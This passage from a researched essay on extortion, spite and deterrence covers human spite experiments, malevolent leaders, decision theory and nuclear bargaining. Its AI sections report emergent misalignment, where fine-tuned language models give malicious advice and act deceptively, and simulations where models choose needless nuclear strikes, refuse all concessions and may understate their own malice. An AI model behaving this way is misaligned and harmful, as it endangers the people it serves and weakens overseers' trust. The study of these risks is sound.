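This is about $455 if s is 0.1, $3,000 if it is 0.5 and $4,750 if it is 1. The last figure equals Bob's payment under the coco value, because when s is 1 Alice cares only about her lead over Bob. She pursues the same lead under the coco value, but as a tactic rather than for its own sake. The price never reaches $10,000, so Bob can always offer a payment that he prefers to the harm.

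The price is higher if Alice enjoys the injury itself but not Bob's paying. She would then want $10,000 × s − $500, which is more than Bob would pay if s is above 1.05.

Paying a sadist not to do harm is closer to moral trade than to giving in to extortion. She would do the harm even if it gave her no leverage, just as Paul would have gone on eating meat if Victoria had offered him nothing. Refusing to pay can make an extorter's threat pointless, but a sadist who isn't paid will do the harm anyway. Someone who never pays extorters might therefore still pay sadists, which gives extorters a reason to pose as sadists.

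Suppose Alice asks Bob for $3,000 and says that she will otherwise press the button for fun. Bob's critical risk is 30 percent, so he should pay as long as more than 30 percent of the people who say this are real sadists. If impostors bring the share below that, he would do better to refuse everyone, and the real sadists would press the button. The impostors would then have made things worse for the sadists' victims without earning anything.

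Impostors are hard to screen out. The best evidence that someone enjoys cruelty is that they have been cruel before, and an impostor might be willing to commit one cruel act to get payments of $500 each. MacAskill's groups that alter their own motives would not have to pretend, because they would actually want others to suffer.

### How common is spite?

Economists have tried to measure spite by letting people harm a stranger for no gain. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) paid 40 students at Tilburg University to evaluate magazine advertisements. After each round, the students could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings, at no cost and with no reward. In one version, the partner could see exactly how much the student had destroyed. In the other, a random loss was added, so the partner could not be sure how much of the loss was deliberate. Students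 destroyed money in 8.5 percent of decisions in the first version and 39.4 percent in the second.

Students who expected to be poorer than their partners did not destroy noticeably more, so envy is not an obvious explanation. Abbink and Sadrieh suggest that people take pleasure in being nasty, but concede that some students may have attacked because they expected their partners to do the same.

Other experiments suggest that this fear of being attacked is important. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews games in which players can pay to wipe out someone's earnings and leave them unable to retaliate. In one such game, nobody did this when only one player had the power, but 77.8 percent did when both had it. In a similar game, about half the players struck first, compared with 4 percent when the other player was defenceless. When offered a shield, most of those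 who had struck chose it instead. But in two other experiments where the victims could do nothing, 11 and 15.5 percent of players still destroyed the victims' money.

Harming others cost nothing in the Tilburg experiment, so anyone with an s even slightly above zero had a reason to do it. We can better measure the strength of spite from experiments in which people lose something by harming others. In a one-round game that Jeon and Mago describe, players lost one unit for every five of another player's units they destroyed, and 25.8 percent chose to destroy units when they could hide it. If fear played no part, the players who did this had an s of at least 0.2.

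In an online experiment by Watson and colleagues, people could give up one point to take three from another player or to give that player three. Of 346 people, 8.4 percent took points and 66.5 percent gave them. The 8.4 percent figure may be too high, because only nine of the 16 spiteful players who later described their choice did so correctly. On the other hand, the bonus at stake was less than a dollar, and the instructions called the other player a "partner", which may have encouraged kindness.

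According to Watson and colleagues, earlier experiments may have exaggerated spite because participants could only do harm or do nothing, and because researchers are less likely to publish null results. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) tested for publication bias in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, which pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants, and found that, if anything, it ran in the other direction. On average, people destroyed something in about 30 percent of cases, and destroyed 20 percent of the maximum possible. They were less likely to destroy anything when others were watching.

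In nearly all these games, the person who does harm loses less money than the victim, so we can learn little from them about how many people have an s above 1, the level at which two sides can no longer make peace. The games also involve small sums and individuals acting alone. Jeon and Mago describe experiments with more than 10,000 people in which destruction rose from about 4 percent to 13 percent when people decided as part of a group and nobody could trace the choice to them. In another experiment, adolescents in eastern Slovakia were more than twice as likely to copy a destructive peer if the victim belonged to the Roma minority.

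There is less evidence about sadism. Medical Xpress (2013) describes an experiment in which 71 people chose between unpleasant tasks, such as cleaning toilets or killing insects. About 27 percent chose to kill the insects, and this group had the highest scores on a scale of sadistic impulses. (The experimenters secretly spared the insects.)

People also sometimes harm those who have just helped them. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each student in a group of four had 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token invested. Students could then see what the others had given and pay one token to take three away from any of them.

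In all the cities, students punished people who had contributed less than they had themselves. In some, they were just as harsh towards people who had contributed the same or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. Average contributions ranged from 29 percent of the tokens in Athens to 90 percent in Boston, and were lowest where antisocial punishment was most common (rank correlation −0.90). Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in those where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging.

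Revenge may be one reason students punished cooperators, because they did so more after being punished themselves. But this effect was clear in only seven of the 16 cities, and Herrmann and colleagues also suggest a desire for dominance and resentment of do-gooders as motives. Giving bystanders the power to punish extorters therefore also lets them punish people who behave well.

### Malevolent people in power

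If extreme spite is rare, its effects depend largely on whether the few people who have it gain power. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that they often do. Althaus and Baumann call people malevolent if they score very high on at least some of four traits: narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). Narcissistic and Machiavellian people tend to be obsessed with power or fame. Ruthlessness can also help malevolent people gain power, especially in unstable countries, where anyone reluctant to betray or murder rivals is at a disadvantage. Althaus and Baumann think that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all had such traits.

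They also expect malevolent people to be more willing to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargaining. They cite a study of criminal offenders, 45 percent of whom had convictions for robbery or extortion. Antisocial personality disorder was more than ten times as common among these offenders as in a comparison group. Another study linked three of the four traits to forceful tactics at work, including threats of punishment.

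Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that the historical argument is less secure. Historians may notice cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in others, and ideology or political instability may matter more than personality. Althaus and Baumann reply that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. This suggests that personality matters, although the three men also governed in very different circumstances.

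They mainly propose developing tests of malevolence that are hard to cheat, and using them on candidates for very powerful positions. A clever liar can easily pass a questionnaire, so they suggest interviews with former associates, thorough background checks and perhaps, one day, brain scans. The people they worry about most have enough self-control to avoid prison and psychiatrists, and know how to seem kind. The tests would have to catch people who hide their malevolence, rather than people who fake it, as Bob has to.

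Even a good test for malevolence would wrongly flag many people. If 1 percent of candidates were malevolent and the test was right 95 percent of the time, about five in six of the people who failed it would not be malevolent. Governments might also use such tests to brand their opponents as psychopaths. *Risks from malevolent actors*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, mentions making non-malevolence a condition of holding political office. However, the organisation knows of very little work on the problem and ranks it below its top priorities.

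Althaus and Baumann think democracy, the separation of powers and political stability already do much to keep malevolent people from power. They would also screen anyone whose feedback shapes powerful AI systems and, if it ever becomes possible to copy brains onto computers, the first people to be copied. They also discuss genetic selection against malevolent traits, but think it is too early to advocate it publicly because it could be abused. None of these measures would stop an extorter like the original Alice, who takes no pleasure in harm.

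### How an AI system could become spiteful

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could give an AI system spiteful goals. One is that spite makes others back down. If agents train by bargaining with each other, those that seem willing to bear large losses in a fight may get better deals, and training will favour whatever goals make them seem that way. This works only if others can tell how spiteful an agent is. In theoretical models Macé and colleagues cite, selection favours neither spite nor altruism when nobody can observe an agent's preferences.

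Training can also reward harm directly, by comparing agents with each other. Caspar Oesterheld gives an example in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Players in a tournament occasionally get a chance to make an opponent lose 100 points, secretly and at no loss to themselves. A player who wants to finish first always has a reason to do this, while a player rewarded for each point has none. With only two entrants, rewarding the winner makes the contest completely zero-sum, like the case in which s is 1. Oesterheld proposes dividing the entrants into two groups, so that they play only against the other group and are ranked only within their own. Each entrant then faces about half as many opponents, which makes the results less informative.

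An AI system might also learn spite by imitating people, who often retaliate when it does them no good, even against someone they know they will never meet again.

Fourth, a useful habit might generalise badly. Suppose a group of agents learns to cooperate because each would punish cheating without limit. As long as nobody cheats, the punishment never happens, so training never corrects its harshness. The agents might then come to value punishment for its own sake, perhaps because that is simpler to learn than judging when punishment is useful.

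Developers could therefore reward agents for their own scores rather than their rank, use fewer zero-sum games, remove vengeful examples from the training data, and search for situations that provoke spite and penalise it there. They would need tests that distinguish spite from justified punishment, so that the agent remains capable of deterrence. Macé and colleagues focus on goals because agents tend to protect their goals from change. If developers could remove spite early in training, the agent might stay free of it even if they failed to instil the other values they intended, but the researchers are not confident that this is possible.

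Removing spite could also make an agent easier to exploit. In the model, an agent whose s falls from 1 to 0 will accept 30 instead of 50, and a rival who knows this can offer it less. Macé and colleagues expect the effect to be small, because rivals may not know how spiteful the agent is or may already have committed to their demands. They also think efforts to reduce spite are most likely to matter for systems that have failed to adopt human values, and there is little reason to protect those systems' bargaining position. On balance, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than harm.

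If other agents cannot detect spite, it is useless as a bargaining tool, which weakens one reason to expect training to produce it. If they can detect it, training is more likely to produce spite, and removing it gives up more bargaining power. The case for removal is therefore strongest when spite comes from rankings, imitation or bad generalisation, since it then does more harm than good even to an agent that wants to bargain well.

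### Harmful personas in language models

Language models trained to behave badly in one narrow task can start to behave badly in others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the original finding, by Betley and colleagues in 2025. They gave models extra training on code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. In unrelated conversations, the models then behaved badly, for example by giving malicious advice or acting deceptively. Models trained on secure code did not do this, and neither did models trained on flawed code presented as teaching material.

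One explanation is that models learn to represent many kinds of character from the text they first train on, and the extra training brings out the nasty ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that this extra training strengthened internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four models. By adjusting single features, they could make well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, or return misaligned models almost to normal. Further training on the human-written documents they examined did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Training a model to respond unpleasantly may therefore matter more than exposing it to unpleasant text.

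Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that harmful training data gives a model an evil persona. They found that models gave worse answers to questions that more closely resembled the harmful data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from that data and "evilness". They found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one model to another, although other work cited in *Follow the Gradient* did find a shared representation. If a malevolent persona exists, a small amount of bad data might make a system generally malevolent, but developers would also have a single thing to look for and suppress. If Li and colleagues are right, the damage should be more local and harder to remove all at once.

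Giving harmful answers also doesn't prove that a model is spiteful. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations. Neither behavior shows that a model would give something up to make someone else worse off. *neuralFOMO* (2025) comes closer to testing this. In one of its games, Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower its opponent's score. But it had been cooperating until the opponent made an aggressive move, so it may have been retaliating.

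Asking models about motives may be unreliable. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares people's ratings of motives with those of Gemma and Claude models, and finds that the models understate malice and overstate virtue. They might also understate any malice of their own.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has decided to concentrate its experimental work on malevolent personas, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). Its earlier experiments dealt mainly with suffering that results from conflict, but its *Model Persona Research Agenda* also covers systems that might want to create suffering even without conflict. Better bargaining would do little to restrain such a system unless someone had enough to offer it.

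## What does nuclear deterrence show about stable threats of mass destruction?

In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, although nine states now have them and some have threatened each other with annihilation for decades. If mutual threats on that scale can deter states from using these weapons for so long, they might also deter groups with rival values from carrying out their threats against each other.

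### How an incredible threat can deter

A government that launches a nuclear attack risks destruction only if its rival can fire back. Bombers on a runway may not survive a first attack, so two governments that rely on them each have a reason to shoot first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether each side could grow more afraid because it knows that the other is afraid. A second-strike force consists of weapons that an attacker cannot find and destroy, such as missiles on submarines. It relieves much of this pressure because a government that has one can wait and still fire back if attacked.

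Nuclear retaliation has the same credibility problem as Alice's button. A government whose cities have been destroyed gains nothing by destroying the attacker's cities, and one that has lost only a border province would be irrational to start a nuclear exchange that would destroy its capital.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never choose a nuclear war can still do things that might start one by accident, such as sending warships to confront a rival's fleet. Suppose two governments each value a disputed territory at 1 and would count a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. If one of them moves in troops and creates a 0.2 percent chance of war, the other faces an expected loss of 2 by staying in the confrontation, twice what the territory is worth, so it does better to leave. Alice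 could create a similar risk by signing a contract that binds her to press her button with a set probability, but in a nuclear crisis the confusion creates the risk without a contract.

The government that creates the risk also has to bear it. It accepts an average loss of 2 for a prize worth 1, which makes sense only if it expects its rival to back down before the danger builds up. Nuclear crises therefore become contests over who will tolerate danger longer. Even if one side backs down nearly every time, the risk accumulates. Fifty crises, each with a 0.2 percent chance of war, would carry a 9.5 percent chance of at least one war. As recently as August 2026, an essay in War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College, recommended this strategy for deterring a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

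### Deterring and compelling

Deterrence uses a threat to keep someone from acting. Schelling coined the word compellence for using a threat to make someone act, and argued in *The Art of Commitment* that this is usually harder. A driver who parks across a road has already made his threat, and anyone who wants to get past must decide whether to crash. To make the parked car move, a second driver has to approach too fast to stop but still leave the parked driver enough time to get out of the way.

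Schelling points out that a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent one needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can keep putting off compliance. "Stop where you are" is also a clearer instruction than "Go back", which leaves open how far. The target also has to believe that complying will end the matter. A government that holds its fire while its rival stays put confirms its promise every day, whereas one that demands territory cannot prove in advance that it won't demand more.

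When Alice demands money from Bob, she is trying to compel him, and when Bob threatens to retaliate if she presses the button, he is trying to deter her. His task is harder if she is already doing what he objects to, because Schelling notes that a threat to stop something under way is partly compellence. Bob should therefore find it easier to prevent a cruel farm from opening than to close one.

Compellence can succeed if the pressure builds slowly and gives the target no clear moment to fight back. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman replied that the French army, which depended entirely on American supplies, would get no more until it left. Schelling reports that this worked.

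### What 81 years without nuclear war can prove

Someone has nearly used nuclear weapons at least 13 times since 1962, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals 13 'disturbing' nuclear near-misses*, which summarises *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis and Pelopidas, 2014), a study for the think tank Chatham House. But the study observes that people, particularly in nuclear-armed countries, tend to see the years since 1945 as a success for deterrence.

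One of these occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba to force the Soviet Union to remove its missiles. Four Soviet submarines reached the area that week, and *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) says all four had authority to launch a nuclear attack without approval from central command. On 27 October American ships dropped practice depth charges to make one of them, B-59, surface. Its captain had lost contact with Moscow and thought war might have begun. According to people on board, he ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, and another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped talk him out of using it. Historians disagree about how close he came to firing.

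The other case involved no deliberate threat. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system, so he told them it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably triggered the warning.

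A supporter of deterrence could say that the safeguards worked in both cases, because someone stopped to think. Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the alarm if he had passed it on. How alarming a near miss should be depends on how many other things would have had to go wrong, which is usually what historians know least about.

The long period without nuclear use is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the risk of nuclear use is p every year, the chance of getting through n years without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the 81 years since 1945, this gives:

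| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of at least one use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 39% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

We can more or less rule out a constant 5 percent yearly risk of nuclear war. But 81 years without one are only about twice as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent as they are if it is 1 percent. Someone who originally thought these two figures equally likely should now think the lower one about twice as likely as the higher one, which leaves a one in three chance that the higher one is right. The real risk has surely varied from year to year, which makes it even harder to estimate.

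Expert forecasts do not settle the question either. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median answers were 5 percent for the experts and 1 percent for the superforecasters, according to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* Spread evenly over 21 years, these figures are about 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year. At either rate, there would probably have been no catastrophe of that size since 1945, so the fact that there hasn't been one gives little help in choosing between the two forecasts.

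The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes an account of the Cuban missile crisis in which the hawks wanted the policy most likely to force the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves wanted the policy least likely to lead to disaster.

Conditions have also changed since the 2024 survey. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. At the start of 2025 the nine nuclear states had roughly 12,000 warheads. Russia and the United States held almost nine-tenths of them, but China's arsenal had grown to about 600 and was expanding quickly. In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. Their nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting, though they may have helped keep it short.

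### Do nuclear weapons win concessions?

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) tested whether nuclear weapons help states extort concessions. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, they examined more than 200 compellent threats that states backed with military force between 1918 and 2001, and found that nuclear states were no more likely than others to get their way. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, nuclear states succeeded 10 times, or 20 percent of the time, while other states succeeded 32 percent of the time. When only the threatener had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 percent.

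These figures do not show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. If nuclear states had done as well as the others, they would have succeeded about 16 times instead of 10, and part of that gap could be luck. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a weapon helps to compel if it helps the threatener seize what it wants or punish the target without serious consequences for itself, and that nuclear weapons do neither. They would ruin a disputed territory, and using them would have serious consequences for the attacker. Most of the threats also did not mention nuclear weapons. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, Sechser and Fuhrmann note that states have rarely backed a compellent demand with an explicit nuclear threat.

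In the same year and journal, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes* examines 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and reports that the side with the larger arsenal was more than ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, while Kroenig compared larger arsenals with smaller ones. They also defined success differently. Kroenig's crises come from a data set that does not separate deterrent threats from compellent ones, as *Militarized Compellent Threats* points out. A state that only kept what it already had could therefore count as a winner in his study, but not in theirs. Both could be right if nuclear weapons are much more useful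 for defending the status quo than for changing it.

Kroenig's result may also be fragile. Higgins reanalysed the data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that the advantage of a larger arsenal disappeared under other reasonable ways of coding the cases. Kroenig also argues, as described in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, that a superior state can press its rival by pointing out that it would kill more of the rival's people than it would lose. Charles Glaser objects there that this does not overcome the standard argument that extra warheads add little once each side can destroy the other. The dispute is partly about whether governments' values have a lower bound, in the sense used for moral views. A government that thinks losing 20 cities is about as bad as losing 40 has little reason to care which side would lose more.

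Success rates can also mislead, because a stronger threatener may demand more and so fail more often. Suppose Alice thinks there is an even chance that Bob is stubborn and would pay $2,900 but not $7,900. If pressing the button costs her $5,000, she should ask for $2,900, which she always gets. If it costs her only $500, her threat is stronger and she should ask for $7,900. She then fails half the time but makes $3,700 on average, which is $800 more.

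Weaker states may also give way before a crisis begins. Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026) that governments know roughly how strong their rivals are and avoid crises they expect to lose. The remaining crises are between well-matched opponents, so arsenals should affect the outcome mainly when a threat takes the target by surprise. If they are right, some of the concessions that nuclear weapons win are missing from data sets of crises. Low success rates for nuclear compellence, such as the 30 percent in their earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), show that open nuclear blackmail usually fails, but they are weak evidence that nuclear weapons give no bargaining power.

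### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The human record contains few nuclear crises and no nuclear war between nuclear powers. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated nuclear crises by having three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced their intended action and then secretly chose their actual one. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more severe by accident, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

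In 95 percent of the 21 games, at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets. When one model took any nuclear-level action, from an alert to a strike, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. Deadlines also changed behaviour substantially. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, but won six of its eight games with a deadline by escalating much further.

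All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war. The online critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that Payne's totals for the models' behaviour include these accidents. This is a fair complaint about how the study describes the models, but the accidents also illustrate the danger in Schelling's idea, because a player who escalates most of the way to frighten an opponent can end up in all-out war by accident.

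The rules rewarded escalation, because whoever took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and territory decided the winner. In one scenario, both players were told that the side that hesitated would face total annihilation. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every finding firmly, and newer models have since replaced the ones he tested.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that such games are evidence about language models, not about how human leaders would behave. They suspect that the models escalate because their training text contains many theories about threats and resolve but much less about how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and models may take these statements at face value.

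Other tests suggest that the models have no settled attitude to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models what a government should do in 76 crises. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model. But when asked the same question five times, with the options in random order, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases.

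In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that it was advising a country already winning against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. The model launched a needless nuclear strike in 93 percent of runs when it had to reason in English and 37 percent when it had to reason in Japanese. Deterrence requires each side to have some idea of what would provoke the other, which would be difficult with a system this sensitive to the language it reasons in.

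### From nuclear powers to value systems

The nuclear standoff resembles the case in which Alice and Bob both have buttons and neither can extract money from the other. Groups with different values might reach a similar balance, in which none can extort the others and all face a small risk of disaster. They could go generations without learning how large that risk is.

The poor record of nuclear blackmail may not be good news for Bob, because Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation for it does not apply to threats to mistreat animals. They think nuclear threats are poor at compelling concessions partly because carrying them out would hurt the punisher so much. Someone who mistreats animals may lose little by it, and if Bob gives suffering enormous weight, the threat can have a very high leverage ratio. By Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasoning, moral extortion could work better than nuclear extortion.

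Nuclear deterrence also depends on leaders who want themselves and their countries to survive. Someone who cares only about an ideal might accept death to advance it, and an AI system with copies elsewhere might not regard the destruction of one copy as a serious loss. To deter them, Bob would have to find out what else they value and threaten that. Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that exploiting the power to hurt requires knowing what the adversary treasures. This was not hard to guess in the Cold War, because American and Soviet leaders both treasured their cities. Both sides could also threaten the same kind of harm in return, whereas a suffering-focused Bob cannot answer Alice's threat in kind without doing what he most wants to prevent.

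If Alice threatens animals on her own land, Bob is also trying to protect third parties who cannot retaliate. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the American promise to defend Western Europe. Schelling notes that many people doubted the United States would use its full force for Europe, although hardly anyone doubts that a country will defend its homeland. The United States tried to make its promise believable by stationing troops in Europe, so that an attack there would also kill Americans. Bob has no obvious way to do the same for Alice's animals.

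Nuclear powers also benefit from a clear line between using nuclear weapons and not using them. Everyone can tell whether one has exploded in a war, and the long habit of never crossing that line makes any first use shocking. Moral threats may have no such line. Schelling describes a child who is told not to go in the water. He dips in his feet, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Alice could similarly start with an ordinary farm and make it slightly crueller every year, without ever doing anything that clearly called for retaliation.

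The Cold War was mostly a contest between two sides that had years to learn each other's habits. Each new party that can threaten mass destruction adds more relationships that have to stay peaceful. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, but a hundred groups with different values would form 4,950. If every pair had a 0.01 percent chance of a disastrous conflict each year, the yearly chance of at least one would be about 0.4 percent with nine parties and 39 percent with a hundred. Most pairs would have no quarrel, so the real difference should be smaller.

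## Does a policy of never giving in work?

A nuclear power can discourage blackmail by threatening to hit back. Bob can more simply refuse ever to pay. Alice threatens him only because she thinks he might give in. If she knew he would always refuse, she would leave him alone, because threatening him couldn't earn her anything and carrying out the threat would cost her $500.

Once Alice has made a threat, Bob will lose $1,000 if he pays and $10,000 if he refuses. Nothing he does will undo the threat, so refusing seems foolish. But if Alice can foresee that he will reason this way, she has good reason to threaten him.

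### What decision theories recommend

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a blackmailer with information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. Once started, her program will publish the information unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop it herself. She always predicts correctly whether the victim will pay, and she starts the program only if he will, because she doesn't want to expose herself.

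Causal decision theory recommends the act that will cause the best outcome. By the time the victim hears from the blackmailer, the program is already running, so paying causes a loss of $1,000 and refusing causes a loss of $1,000,000. A causal agent therefore pays, and the blackmailer, who knows this, targets causal agents. Before any threat arrived, such an agent would have spent money to bind itself to refuse.

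Functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a procedure, and the blackmailer has modelled that procedure to predict the decision. The agent chooses the output that would lead to the best outcome. If the procedure outputs paying, the blackmailer starts the program and the agent loses $1,000. If it outputs refusing, she foresees this and never starts the program. The agent therefore refuses, and would do so even after receiving the blackmail letter.

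Updateless decision theory gives the same answer. The agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning whether a letter would come, and that policy is to refuse.

These theories do not always recommend refusing. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09 percent of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 payment. At 0.11 percent, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so a functional agent pays.

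Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed. An agent who follows it also pays this blackmailer, and can even end up paying someone who cannot hurt it. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), a woman has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor writes to her only if the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000, or if it is infested and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would be news that the house is sound, so an evidential agent pays, although the money does nothing about the termites, while causal and functional agents refuse.

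Many people find it absurd to receive a genuine blackmail letter and lose $1,000,000 rather than pay $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the conclusion is odd, but answer that agents who reason this way end up richer. A causal decision theorist can reply that it is useful to be the kind of person who refuses, but that refusing is still irrational once the letter has arrived.

Bob doesn't need to settle that dispute if he has some other way to make himself refuse, such as a contract with a heavy penalty for paying. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an AI system could publicly rewrite its goals so that giving in to blackmail would be very bad by its own standards. The new goals would need a careful definition of blackmail, since the system might still want to bribe some of its enemies to change sides.

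### When the threat comes anyway

Refusal protects Bob only if Alice knows about it, believes it, can still change her plans, and would rather not press the button.

The United States has had trouble with the first two conditions. In 1973 gunmen in Khartoum seized two American diplomats and demanded the release of prisoners, including the man who had killed Robert Kennedy. President Nixon said publicly that the government would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the gunmen murdered both men and a Belgian official. The government has officially refused concessions to terrorist kidnappers since then. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins 2018) counts 356 Americans in a database of terrorist kidnappings between 1970 and 2016. Remote tribal groups or lone individuals, who had probably never heard of the policy, carried out 18 of the kidnappings.

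Better-informed kidnappers had reasons to doubt that the United States would never give in. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages in Lebanon released, and the kidnappers there went on taking new ones. American families and companies have often paid ransoms when the government would not. Some terrorists suspected that successful rescues were really secret deals.

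Alice may also have committed herself before she learned of Bob's policy. If a contract already forces her to press the button when he refuses, his refusal can't prevent the threat and only makes her carry it out. This is how commitment races end badly. Under functional decision theory, Bob should pay if Alice would have threatened him whatever his policy was, since a policy of refusing would not have deterred her. But if he pays everyone who can no longer back down, other extorters will have a reason to make themselves unable to back down too.

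Carrying out a threat can also improve the threatener's reputation. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the examples of mafia members who gain authority this way and school bullies who gain status. Baumann expects reputational effects to hurt the threatener more often than they help, but is far from sure. According to Jenkins, terrorists have killed American hostages partly to attract recruits and to put pressure on other countries whose citizens they held. Bob's refusal would give Alice a chance to make $100 by pressing the button if doing so would frighten her other victims into paying her an extra $600.

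A spiteful Alice needs no audience, because she wants to press the button anyway.

### How many threats must refusal prevent?

Suppose a large company known to pay would receive 40 threats in a century, each with a demand for $1 million. If it were known to refuse, it would receive only two, from people who had misjudged it, and one of them would carry out the threat. A reputation for refusing would cut the number of threats by 95 percent but raise the share carried out from zero to half.

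| Harm from an executed threat | Total loss if the company always pays | Total loss if it always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $40 million | $10 million |
| $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| $100 million | $40 million | $100 million |

In general, refusing is better on average if

H / D < N / E

Here H is the harm from an executed threat, D is the demand, N is the number of threats that a known payer would receive, and E is the number that people would carry out against a known refuser. For the company, N / E is 40. For the blackmailer with the program, N / E is 1 divided by her error rate, so a victim who stands to lose 1,000 times the demand should refuse only if that rate is below 0.1 percent.

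A larger threatened harm does not weaken the case for refusal if the demand grows in proportion, but a target cannot pay more than it owns. In the earlier example, the threatener has 1 percent of the world's resources and the target has 30 percent. If the badness ratio (k) is 100, the threatener can do harm worth 100 and demand at most 30. Refusing is then better if the number of threats carried out is less than 30 percent of the number a payer would receive. If k is 10,000, the harm is 10,000 but the demand is still at most 30, so the share has to be below 0.3 percent. The agents with the most to fear from threats are therefore the ones for whom the fewest misjudgments by threateners would make refusing worse than paying.

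### Giving in some of the time

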